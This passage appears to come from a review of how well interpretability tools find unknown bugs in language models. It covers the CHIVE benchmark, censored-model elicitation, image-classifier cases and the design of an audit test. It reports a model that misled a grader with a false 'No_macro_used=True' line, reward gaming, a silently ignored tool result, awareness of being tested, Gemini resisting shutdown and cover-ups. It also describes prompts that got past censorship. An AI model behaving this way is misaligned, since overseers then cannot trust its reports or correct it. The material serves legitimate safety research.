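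### How CHIVE finds and tests a behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline in which AI models look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigate its causes. In one conversation, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B explained an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to `max - 1`, then adds `min`. So `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said the range was 2 to 9.

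The pipeline has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. The tool test used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and another model uses this question to count how often it occurs. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of its 30 answers.
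3. **Investigate.** The agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and counts again. It does this about 10–15 times for each behaviour. When it renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 answers had the error.
4. **Verify.** An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. The researchers keep investigations that score at least 8.

Each investigation costs about $2 in fees for Opus. The one for `randomNum` included these experiments:

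| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename them to `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Add a comment that explains what the two numbers do | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

Gemma apparently relies on the names. It usually does the arithmetic correctly, then gives a summary that contradicts it. Adding a comment that explains the arithmetic makes little difference.

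This is a real but small bug. Other behaviours CHIVE finds are just odd. For example, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted".

### Turning experiments into true and false claims

The researchers don't treat the agent's explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They use only the measured results. Each result becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If $r_0$ is the rate before the edit and $r_1$ is the rate after it, then the claim is

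$$\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } |r_1 - r_0| \geq 0.50\\ \text{false} & \text{if } |r_1 - r_0| \leq 0.15\end{cases}$$

They discard anything in between, so chance variation among 30 answers is unlikely to mislabel a claim. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` gives a true claim, and removing the rest of the script gives a false one. Asking Gemma to look for bugs can't be used, because it lowered the error rate by 44 points, which falls in the discarded range. That edit was based on the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code. The agent listed this idea as refuted, even though the edit halved the error rate, which is a good reason to score tools against the measurements rather than the explanations.

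Each investigation contributes up to two true claims and two false ones. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought each edit was worth trying. The researchers removed claims that had vague causes, involved edits that changed several things at once, or relied on results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model.

The test asks a predictor, also an AI agent, for the probability that each claim is true. The main score is AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study. The name is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how many true claims and how many false ones a predictor would accept at each possible cut-off. Here the area equals the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, with ties counting as half:

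$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{true}} > p_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{true}} = p_{\text{false}})$$

Suppose a predictor gives two true claims probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and two false claims 0.5 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a true claim with a false one, and the true claim has the higher probability in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so being equally overcautious about every claim doesn't lower a predictor's score.

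### Three tools and no uplift

The baseline predictor saw only the conversation transcript and the claim. Each of the other predictors could also use one tool, up to five times per claim. With an activation oracle, the predictor chose part of the transcript and asked a question about the activations there. With an NLA or an SAE, it chose up to 32 positions in the text. The NLA returned a description of the activation at each position, and the SAE returned a list of the 15 most active features there.

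None of the tools improved predictions about Gemma, whichever company's model did the predicting:

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did significantly worse with the NLA and the SAE. The tools did not improve Opus's predictions about Qwen3-8B either, including when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before it answered.

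The researchers tried several ways to get a better result, but none produced any uplift. When they varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions from 16 to 64, the change in AUROC stayed between -0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions and settings for each tool. They also tried all 4,433 claims about Gemma without the filters.

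Bias against the tools probably doesn't explain the result, because all four researchers had helped develop activation oracles and three had worked on NLAs. If anything, the comparison favoured the tools, because predictors with a tool had everything available in the baseline and could do more work on each claim.

### Mentioning a feature isn't showing that it matters

The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. But the predictor could usually find both in the transcript, and the correct prediction depended on whether the feature caused the behaviour. An AI judge checked whether the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated this causal link for 479 claims about edits that did change the behaviour. They did so for three claims, or 0.6%. When the judge read the descriptions at every position in the transcript, rather than only at the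 positions the predictor had chosen, the figure was still only 1.2%.

Vaguer hints from the NLA gave some support to the proposed cause for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction changed its AUROC by only 0.001.

The tools' outputs did influence the predictors. After using the NLA, Opus was more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%.

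In an earlier run, an NLA misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set when they stream on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function, and changing the default eliminated the behaviour. But the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor attributed the lookup to xqc's fame and ruled out the default. Without the NLA, the predictor had identified the default as the source of the name.

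The researchers think the tools did better in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up as something that doesn't belong. When a model is playing Taboo, its secret word is active even though it doesn't appear in the conversation, so an investigator can look for concepts that are out of place. Natural behaviours don't produce this kind of anomaly. Two words in the prompt cause the `randomNum` error, and a tool that lists what the model is representing will list those words along with hundreds of others.

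*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from formal definitions. Under those definitions, a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only on information missing from the input, such as a secret the model learned in fine-tuning.

Experiments with activation oracles also fit this account. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests oracles on tasks where they can't succeed by reconstructing nearby text. In one task, described further in the forum post *current activation oracles are hard to use*, Qwen3-32B worked on maths problems, some of which lacked a necessary number. The researchers chose 54 snippets, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in its reasoning whether or not anything was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for the complete and incomplete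 problems in 53 of 54 cases, and never identified what was missing. But it did detect when the researchers shifted the model's activations slightly towards "pirate", before the text had visibly changed. Like many planted behaviours, the pirate concept was out of place in its context.

CHIVE doesn't test the explanation directly, though. In an auditing game, an investigator has to identify a behaviour, while CHIVE's questions are about whether a particular edit would change one. Any difference in results could therefore come from the type of question rather than from whether the behaviour was planted. *Pando* suggests that the question matters a lot, because its rules were planted and SAEs still failed to identify which field of a car's description the model used. A fairer comparison would use CHIVE's questions on models with planted behaviours.

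A tool could also help by making information in the text easier to use. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B guessed hidden attributes of a text, such as the writer's native language. It was more accurate when reading NLA descriptions than when reading the text itself, for almost every phrasing of the question. In CHIVE, the predictors were far more capable than the models they studied, so they may have needed such help less. An auditor that is no more capable than its target might gain more from the same tool.

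### Can better tools do the task?

The causal information may be in the activations but missed by today's tools, or it may be available only from the model's weights. One way to find out is to train a model on the task. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tens of thousands of claims about itself, and it then predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus did from the transcript. But Llama 3.1 8B did equally well after training on the same claims about Qwen, so there is no evidence that Qwen was using information about its own workings that an outsider lacked.

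Others are working on the tools' training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reruns CHIVE on a newer Qwen model to produce training examples for an observer model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest reductions in vagueness and hallucination when oracles are trained on questions they can't answer by reconstructing text. The CHIVE researchers had tried oracles with similar extra training on Qwen3-8B, but these did no better than the original.

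### What the test leaves out

Nobody needs an interpretability tool for this task, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. The researchers accept this and defend the test as a proxy. People most need these tools for questions whose answers they can't check, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected signs that it was being tested. A benchmark can't score a tool on those questions, but it can include similar ones with known answers. If a tool fails these, there is little reason to trust it on the questions that can't be checked.

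How much the failure counts as evidence about other questions depends on how similar they are to the ones tested. In a comment on the forum version of the researchers' blog post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks calls it a fair test that made him think less of the tools, but he had been more hopeful about cases where behavioural methods struggle. For example, it is hard to build a completely realistic scenario that gives a model the chance to kill someone, so researchers can't easily vary the realism and see whether the model's behaviour changes. CHIVE's behaviours all depend on something in the prompt that an agent could edit, which favours investigators who only read and write text.

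CHIVE's behaviours are also simple. In the blog post on *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. A reader of the forum version asked whether many of CHIVE's behaviours come from correlations in the training data, with little processing for a tool to detect. Both ideas are plausible but have little evidence so far. The researchers conclude that, until tools that read activations improve results on a test like this one, people should treat causal claims based on the tools' outputs as only suggestive.

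Predictors also had read-only access. They couldn't edit the prompt, because that would have meant running the experiment they were supposed to predict, or change the model's activations, because that would have come close to it. The rule is reasonable, but it excludes steering and activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run. The test also didn't include gradient methods, the ones that helped in *Pando*. So the result applies to tools that read activations, and is only weak evidence about other white-box tools. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without running them.

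The most serious limitation for finding unknown bugs is that much of the work is done before the predictor starts. The screening step has already identified the behaviour, and the claim gives a possible cause. In AuditBench, by contrast, the SAE's best result came from suggesting a topic that the agent hadn't considered.

The researchers reply that they expect a frontier model to almost always guess roughly the right cause of a behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. They support this by re-examining published discoveries made with an NLA. If they are right, the harder job is telling good guesses from bad ones, which is what CHIVE measures. But this applies only after someone has noticed the behaviour, and the researchers accept that a tool could still be valuable for scanning large numbers of transcripts for signs of trouble.

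CHIVE is itself a way of finding bugs, and it needs only black-box access. It produced 1,408 investigations of Gemma from fewer than 5,000 prompts. A test closer to real bug-finding would give the investigator agent a white-box tool and measure whether the agent found more behaviours or explained them with fewer experiments.

Such a test would still miss rare bugs, because the behaviour has to occur in at least 30% of answers. Counterfactual experiments can also miss a cause when several are each enough on their own, as Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. If an engineer covers the token on an X-ray and the classifier identifies the hospital from other parts of the image, the diagnosis stays the same. The claim that covering the token changes the diagnosis is then correctly labelled false, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the classifier ignores tokens.

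### Brittle maths and censored facts

A planned competition applies the same idea to mathematics. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose giving entrants an olympiad problem that a model has solved and asking whether the model would still be right after changes such as different numbers. The organisers get the answers by running the model on the changed versions. In early trials on one model, a probe on its activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures have wide margins of error. Entrants can train on labelled examples, so the competition tests whether a model's internals reveal a known kind of weakness, not whether a tool can uncover an unfamiliar one.

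Another source of ground truth is a model that hides things it knows. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. The developers presumably intended the censorship, so it isn't a bug, but the researchers didn't have to plant it. The researchers wrote 90 questions with the help of other models and compiled more than 1,500 facts that honest answers might include.

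Simple methods did very well. One was to present the question as plain text outside the chat format, with "Unbiased AI" named as the next speaker. Another was to put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the question. Both also worked on much larger models. With further training on general honesty data, the smaller Qwen model revealed 73% of the facts over ten answers, up from 26%. To detect false answers, the researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes used less compute and were about as good on the smaller model, but worse on the larger one.

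In AuditBench, having the model write the user's side of the conversation was among the best methods when a helper model wrote the prompts. With the censored models, however, a version of this technique made the answers less honest than ordinary chat did. The two studies used the technique differently, but this is another reason not to assume that a tool's success with planted behaviours will carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

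SAEs again added little. Casademunt and colleagues found a few features that seemed to provide extra information, but most simply reflected the words in the text.

Activation oracles were harder to judge, because the Qwen3 oracle started as a copy of Qwen3 and already knew the censored facts. In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the transcript did about as well as the oracle with activations on most prompts. On some questions the oracle revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship.

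## Reports of bugs found in working models

Developers and researchers also use interpretability tools on models that nobody built for a test, and they sometimes report that a tool revealed a fault nobody knew about. These reports describe the very situation that planted bugs only imitate. But most come from the people who built the tool, and few include a comparison with working without it. Four questions help in judging how much credit the tool deserves:

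1. Did the tool come before the suspicion? If somebody had already noticed the fault and guessed its cause, the tool at most confirmed the guess.
2. Did anyone confirm the finding by other means, such as editing the input?
3. Would a cheaper method have found it, such as reading the model's answers or searching its training data?
4. Did the finding lead to a fix?

The order of events matters in the X-ray study because, although the heatmaps located the metal token, the lower scores in Indiana were enough to show that something was wrong.

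### A tag on the horses

In an early case from image models, the heatmaps came first. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both were trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both did very well on the test photographs, including those of horses.

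The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that divides a model's output $f(x)$ among the pixels of the image, so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and people who used the collection had overlooked it. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

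This is the same kind of bug as the hospital token, but there was no low score to point to it. Ordinary testing couldn't have revealed it because the test photographs had the tags too. Unlike the people in the dog study who recommended a faulty model despite its heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues could compare two models' heatmaps for the same picture and edit the picture to test their suspicion.

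Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar heatmaps. It sorted the horse pictures into four groups. In two of them the classifier relied on the tag, in one on the horse and rider, and in one on hurdles and other surroundings.

SpRAy then exposed a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the sound model of the two. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the edges of others. On pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a clue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. The case is unusually informative because the same researchers missed the bug when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, then found it once SpRAy had sorted the heatmaps for them.

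A third example is weaker evidence that heatmaps help people find bugs. A network that played a pinball game scored very well, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers looked at the games, they saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely. Anyone who watched the network play could have noticed this without a heatmap.

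### A cat on an envelope

SNAFUE, which looks for natural pictures that have the same effect on a classifier as a synthetic patch, produced many more faults. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) applied it to an ordinary ImageNet classifier with no trojans. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the five classes that the classifier most confused it with. They then searched 265,457 pictures for ones that would cause this confusion when pasted onto a photograph, and kept ten for each of the 5,000 pairs.

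The classifier tends to label an envelope "carton" when a cat is pasted onto it, and it labels a tandem bicycle "tricycle" when a young child is on it. Both errors probably reflect the training photographs, in which cats sit in boxes and children ride tricycles. Other errors are stranger, such as labeling red and orange cars "fiddler crab".

Of the 50,000 pasted pictures, 6.9% worked at least half the time. As a control, the researchers pasted in pieces cut from photographs of the wrong class, and 10.4% of these worked at least half the time. The control doesn't find bugs, because a classifier reasonably answers "carton" when someone has pasted a carton onto the envelope. SNAFUE leaves out any picture that the classifier associates closely with the wrong class, so the comparison suggests that unrelated pictures were about two thirds as likely to work as pictures of the wrong class.

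The method's last step confirms each finding by running the classifier on the altered photographs. But this only shows how the classifier responds to pasted pictures. It might correctly label an envelope photographed next to a real cat. Also, "cat" is a person's summary of what ten patches have in common.

A simpler program could paste every picture onto every photograph and record the mistakes. With 50 photographs for each pair of classes, that would take about 13 million runs of the classifier per pair. SNAFUE first shortlists 300 pictures, which reduces this to 15,000 runs plus the work of making the synthetic patches.

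The method did badly when used to find natural pictures that could make the classifier mistake clothing for something in traffic. Only one of 1,000 patches caused this mistake at least half the time. This test had more practical importance, because a car's vision system that made the mistake might fail to recognise a pedestrian. Casper and colleagues suggest training on the altered photographs to repair such faults, but leave this to future work.

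### Replies in Russian to English prompts

The most detailed case from a language model comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the whole prompt was in English. People could notice this without an interpretability tool, but the reason was unclear.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to one of these conversations. Its descriptions suggested that the model had picked up on slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker, and had fixated on Russian as the user's first language. The word "vodka" in the prompt did not seem to be the trigger, because the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne".

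They then counted mentions of languages in the NLA's descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to another language: Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, one in each. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not mentioning languages at random.

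The model seemed to be guessing a user's "real" language from almost no evidence. The researchers suspected that it had learned to do this from faulty fine-tuning data in which, for example, someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the reply in Russian. A model trained on many such pairs has to predict a Russian answer to an English question, and it can only do this well by detecting signs that the prompt was originally in Russian. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

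An NLA can invent details. In the same paper, descriptions of a two-line poem about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the poem. The researchers found that an NLA's claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than its specific claims, and that claims repeated at several positions were more reliable. The references to Russian were general and recurred across descriptions.

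The evidence about the cause is good but incomplete. Anthropic writes in its announcement that the data caused the behaviour, while the claim in the paper is only that the data corroborated the hypothesis. A direct test would be to remove the faulty examples, retrain the model and see whether the Russian replies stop. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report such a test or say whether anyone corrected the data.

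A simpler method might also have worked. An engineer could have used a simple language-identification program to search the fine-tuning data for English prompts with foreign-language replies. The results would have included the faulty pairs along with some harmless translation requests. But the engineer would first have had to suspect the data, and the NLA led the researchers to suspect it.

### Other findings from audits of Claude

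In the same audit, automated tests of the model's behaviour showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one example, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return a wrong answer. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on it, rather than being deliberately deceptive. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. They checked part of this explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91,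 from before the tool call, had more influence on the answer than a feature for the tool's 92. The graph supports the claim about the early calculation, but is weaker evidence about whether the model intended to deceive. A black-box check would be to use problems too hard for the model to solve without the tool.

In another case, the model kept answering 48 although its own working led to 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used the NLA to investigate.

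A more worrying example comes from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script that read "No_macro_used=True". According to the NLA, it was thinking about how to mislead the grader. Anyone who read the script could see the cheating, so the NLA added only the motive.

Motives are difficult to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to confirm one in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, turned the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction, which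 suggests the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that somebody is testing it, which can make a safety test misleading. In a test of whether the model destroys files while coding, the NLA's descriptions showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% for real conversations.

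Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test. These checks are sensible, but they don't show that 26% is the right number. In one test, where the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. The researchers accept that asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test might also work, but they note that a deceptive model could lie and that the question itself might prompt new reasoning.

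### What developers publish about their audits

Anthropic reports some of these cases in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The card for Opus 4.6 describes how Anthropic tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. The card for Mythos Preview discusses the model's unspoken awareness of tests and graders, and cases where it covered up wrongdoing.

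*Would this change your answer?* examines how the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use such tools. It mentions their use in detecting unspoken awareness of tests, reasoning about graders, and unexpressed negative emotions. No one can check the answer in any of these cases, and the cards present most examples with warnings about how far to trust them. This caution is appropriate, but it means the cards add few confirmed discoveries.

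Some reports are too brief to assess. When Anthropic introduced its auditing agents in 2025, it wrote that the agent with interpretability tools and the one that holds hundreds of conversations had both found "various notable model behaviors" in real audits. The example it gave, Claude's tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss", came from the agent that only holds conversations.

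Google DeepMind's researchers didn't need white-box tools to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown, but SAEs helped them notice telltale formatting, such as closing brackets, in their training data. This fault was in a dataset, not a released model, but finding it led to a fix.

| Finding | Did the tool come first? | Confirmed by other means? | Would a cheaper method have worked? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
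| Source tag on horses | Yes | Yes, by moving the tag | Not ordinary test scores | None reported |
| Padding on aeroplanes | Yes | Yes, by changing the padding | Inspecting heatmaps by hand did not | None reported |
| Cats on envelopes and similar | Yes | Yes, for pasted pictures | Yes in principle, with far more computing | None reported |
| Replies in Russian | For the cause only | Partly, by matching training data | Probably, by searching the data | None reported |
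| Ignored tool result | For the cause only | Partly, by attribution graphs | Probably, with harder problems | None reported |
| False "no macro" line | For the motive only | Only in a simpler setting | For the cheating, but not the motive | None reported |
| Unspoken awareness of tests | No | Indirectly | Possibly, by asking the model | None reported |
| Brackets in training data | Yes | Yes, by reading the data | Probably | Cleaned data |

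The image cases are older and involve simpler models, but they are better evidence that interpretability tools can help people find unknown bugs. The researchers used the tool before they suspected a bug, and they could determine whether the bug was real by editing an image. In most of the language-model cases, somebody had already noticed the odd behaviour, and the tool helped to explain it.

### Could a model have guessed the cause?

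If a tool's main contribution is to suggest an explanation, asking a language model for ideas is an easier alternative. CHIVE tested this alternative on four of the published NLA cases. Three were bugs: the Russian replies, the ignored tool result and the repeated wrong answer. The fourth was the finding that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it plans a word for the second rhyme before it starts the second line.

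The researchers wrote a description of each behaviour that left out its cause, then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for their five best explanations. Both models finished training before the NLA paper came out, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. The researchers repeated this ten times per model and had another model judge which explanation, if any, matched the published cause.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
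|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignored tool result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An auditor with no access to the model's activations could therefore have guessed the cause quite quickly. This seriously challenges the claim that NLAs are valuable because they generate hypotheses.

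Several limitations weaken the result. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which made it hard not to favour the details that turned out to matter. The test covered only four cases, and published cases probably have neater explanations than most. The judge also had to decide how close a guess must be to count as a match. This matters because "something is wrong with the multilingual training data" is a much less useful lead than "someone translated the prompts but not the replies".

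The test also began after somebody had found and described the behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a language model would detect something odd in thousands of ordinary conversations.

### Choosing between explanations

An auditor with three plausible guesses still has to find out which is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA's output is better evidence than the answer to a direct question. If an auditor asks an activation oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question itself may prompt a yes. An NLA receives no such hint, so a mention of Russian in its output is stronger evidence.

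How much more depends on how often the same hint turns up for wrong explanations. If $H$ is an explanation and $E$ is a hint that supports it, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

In CHIVE, such hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a ratio of about 1.6. If an auditor starts with three equally likely explanations, a hint of this quality raises the probability of one of them from 33% to about 44%. This overstates the gain, because the transcript already contained much of the same information.

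The ratio was probably higher for the Russian replies. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language that the model later used and hardly ever mentioned other languages, which is hard to explain if the switch was a random glitch. The ratio would be even higher if the researchers had shown that the NLA rarely mentions Russian when the model answers similar prompts in English.

An experiment often narrows down hypotheses better than an NLA does. A single edit, swapping "vodka" for "champagne", almost completely ruled out one explanation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, and using one on every position becomes impractical in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Using an NLA to narrow down hypotheses therefore makes most sense when the auditor can't run an experiment that would settle the question. This is the case for hidden motives and awareness of tests,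 but without such an experiment it is also hard to know when the NLA is wrong about them.

### Successes without a total

One well-confirmed case is enough to refute the claim that interpretability tools never reveal unknown bugs, and the source tag on the horse photos is such a case. But published successes alone don't show how often a tool works. As an invented example, suppose a team publishes four discoveries made with an NLA. The paper could be the same whether the team used the NLA on five puzzling behaviours or on 400. If it was five, the tool is excellent. If it was 400, and the other 396 investigations led nowhere or to a wrong explanation, an auditor should hesitate to spend a week on the tool.

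The reports also leave out what the auditors would have found in the same time without the tool, so nobody can calculate uplift from them. The largest gap is the number of bugs that nobody found, which even a complete record of every investigation would not include.

Tools may also have helped more often than the published cases suggest, because a company may fix an embarrassing fault without announcing it or consider a finding too minor to write up. Outsiders can't tell whether this effect outweighs selection in the other direction.

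The audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Such a result is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the audit missed.

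## How to build a test: design choices and their arithmetic

Suppose a company sells household appliances and uses a language model to answer its customers. Its engineers check every new version of the model before release, and they are thinking of buying a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They need to run a test to learn whether, and how often, it would help them find bugs they don't already know about.

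### The task and the comparison

Each engineer works on one model at a time, with two hours and a fixed amount of computing. At the end, they either submit up to three reports or say that they found no bug. A report must state what the model does and when. "It offers a full refund whenever a customer mentions a lawyer" is specific enough to count, but "it is too generous" is not. The judge who scores the reports doesn't know which tools the engineer had.

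The engineers know that only some of the models have a planted bug, but not how many do. In AuditBench, the agent's instructions said that there was definitely something to find, but people checking a real model don't know whether there is.

The test has three arms, which differ only in what the engineers can use:

- In the first arm, they can only chat with the model.
- In the second, they also have the best cheap alternative. Here, that is a helper model that writes a hundred varied prompts and returns the replies.
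- In the third, they can chat with the model and use the NLA.

Comparing the third arm with the first shows whether the NLA adds anything, and comparing it with the second shows whether the NLA is worth buying. The company is deciding whether to buy, so it names the second comparison as the main one before the test starts. Otherwise it could pick whichever comparison came out best, and one of several may look good by chance. If the engineers would keep using the helper model after buying the NLA, the third arm should include both.

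The two hours include time spent waiting for a tool, and the computing budget covers the model under study, the helper model, and the NLA. The cost of building the NLA is counted separately, because the company would spread it over many audits.

Everyone first spends half a day practising each method on models whose bugs they can look up afterwards. Without this training, the test would partly measure people's unfamiliarity with the NLA. The company could also add a fourth arm that uses NLA descriptions from an unrelated model as a placebo, like the fake explanations given to the fraud analysts.

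There are 24 engineers and 72 models. Each engineer spends 18 hours auditing nine different models in random order, three in each arm. A very good engineer therefore helps all three arms equally. Every model also goes through all three arms, with a different engineer each time. The disadvantage is that engineers may carry ideas from one arm to another. For example, someone who has seen lawyers mentioned in the NLA's output may start asking every model about lawyers.

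### The models

Of the 72 models, 48 each have a different planted bug and 24 are clean. People who don't work on the NLA choose the bugs, which its developers never see. The developers tune their tool on separate models, much as Sheshadri and colleagues set aside six of their 14 behaviours for tuning. The company plants the bugs in several ways because the planting method can favour one tool over another.

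The clean models get the same amount of fine-tuning as the buggy ones, on similar conversations without the bug. If the company used the original model instead, engineers could tell the two groups apart by side effects of fine-tuning, such as odd phrasing.

The company also has to check its test models for bugs it didn't mean to plant. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 transcripts of their agent's investigations, they found that some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled. They traced it to a mistake in the data for the harder of their two kinds of training against confessions, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments.

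*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that includes two other checks, a positive control and a null test. A positive control is a case with a known effect. Here it could be an extra model that insults every customer. If engineers miss that, something is wrong with the set-up. A null test compares two things known to be the same. The company could have AI agents do the chat-only arm twice. If the two runs differ by 15 points, a 15-point difference between arms is little evidence of a real effect.

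### Answers that are right by luck

In a multiple-choice test, some people choose the right answer without knowing it. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, people who saw images from all nine methods picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time. Suppose a share $k$ of them recognised the trigger and the rest chose at random. The share of right answers would be $k + (1-k)/8$, so

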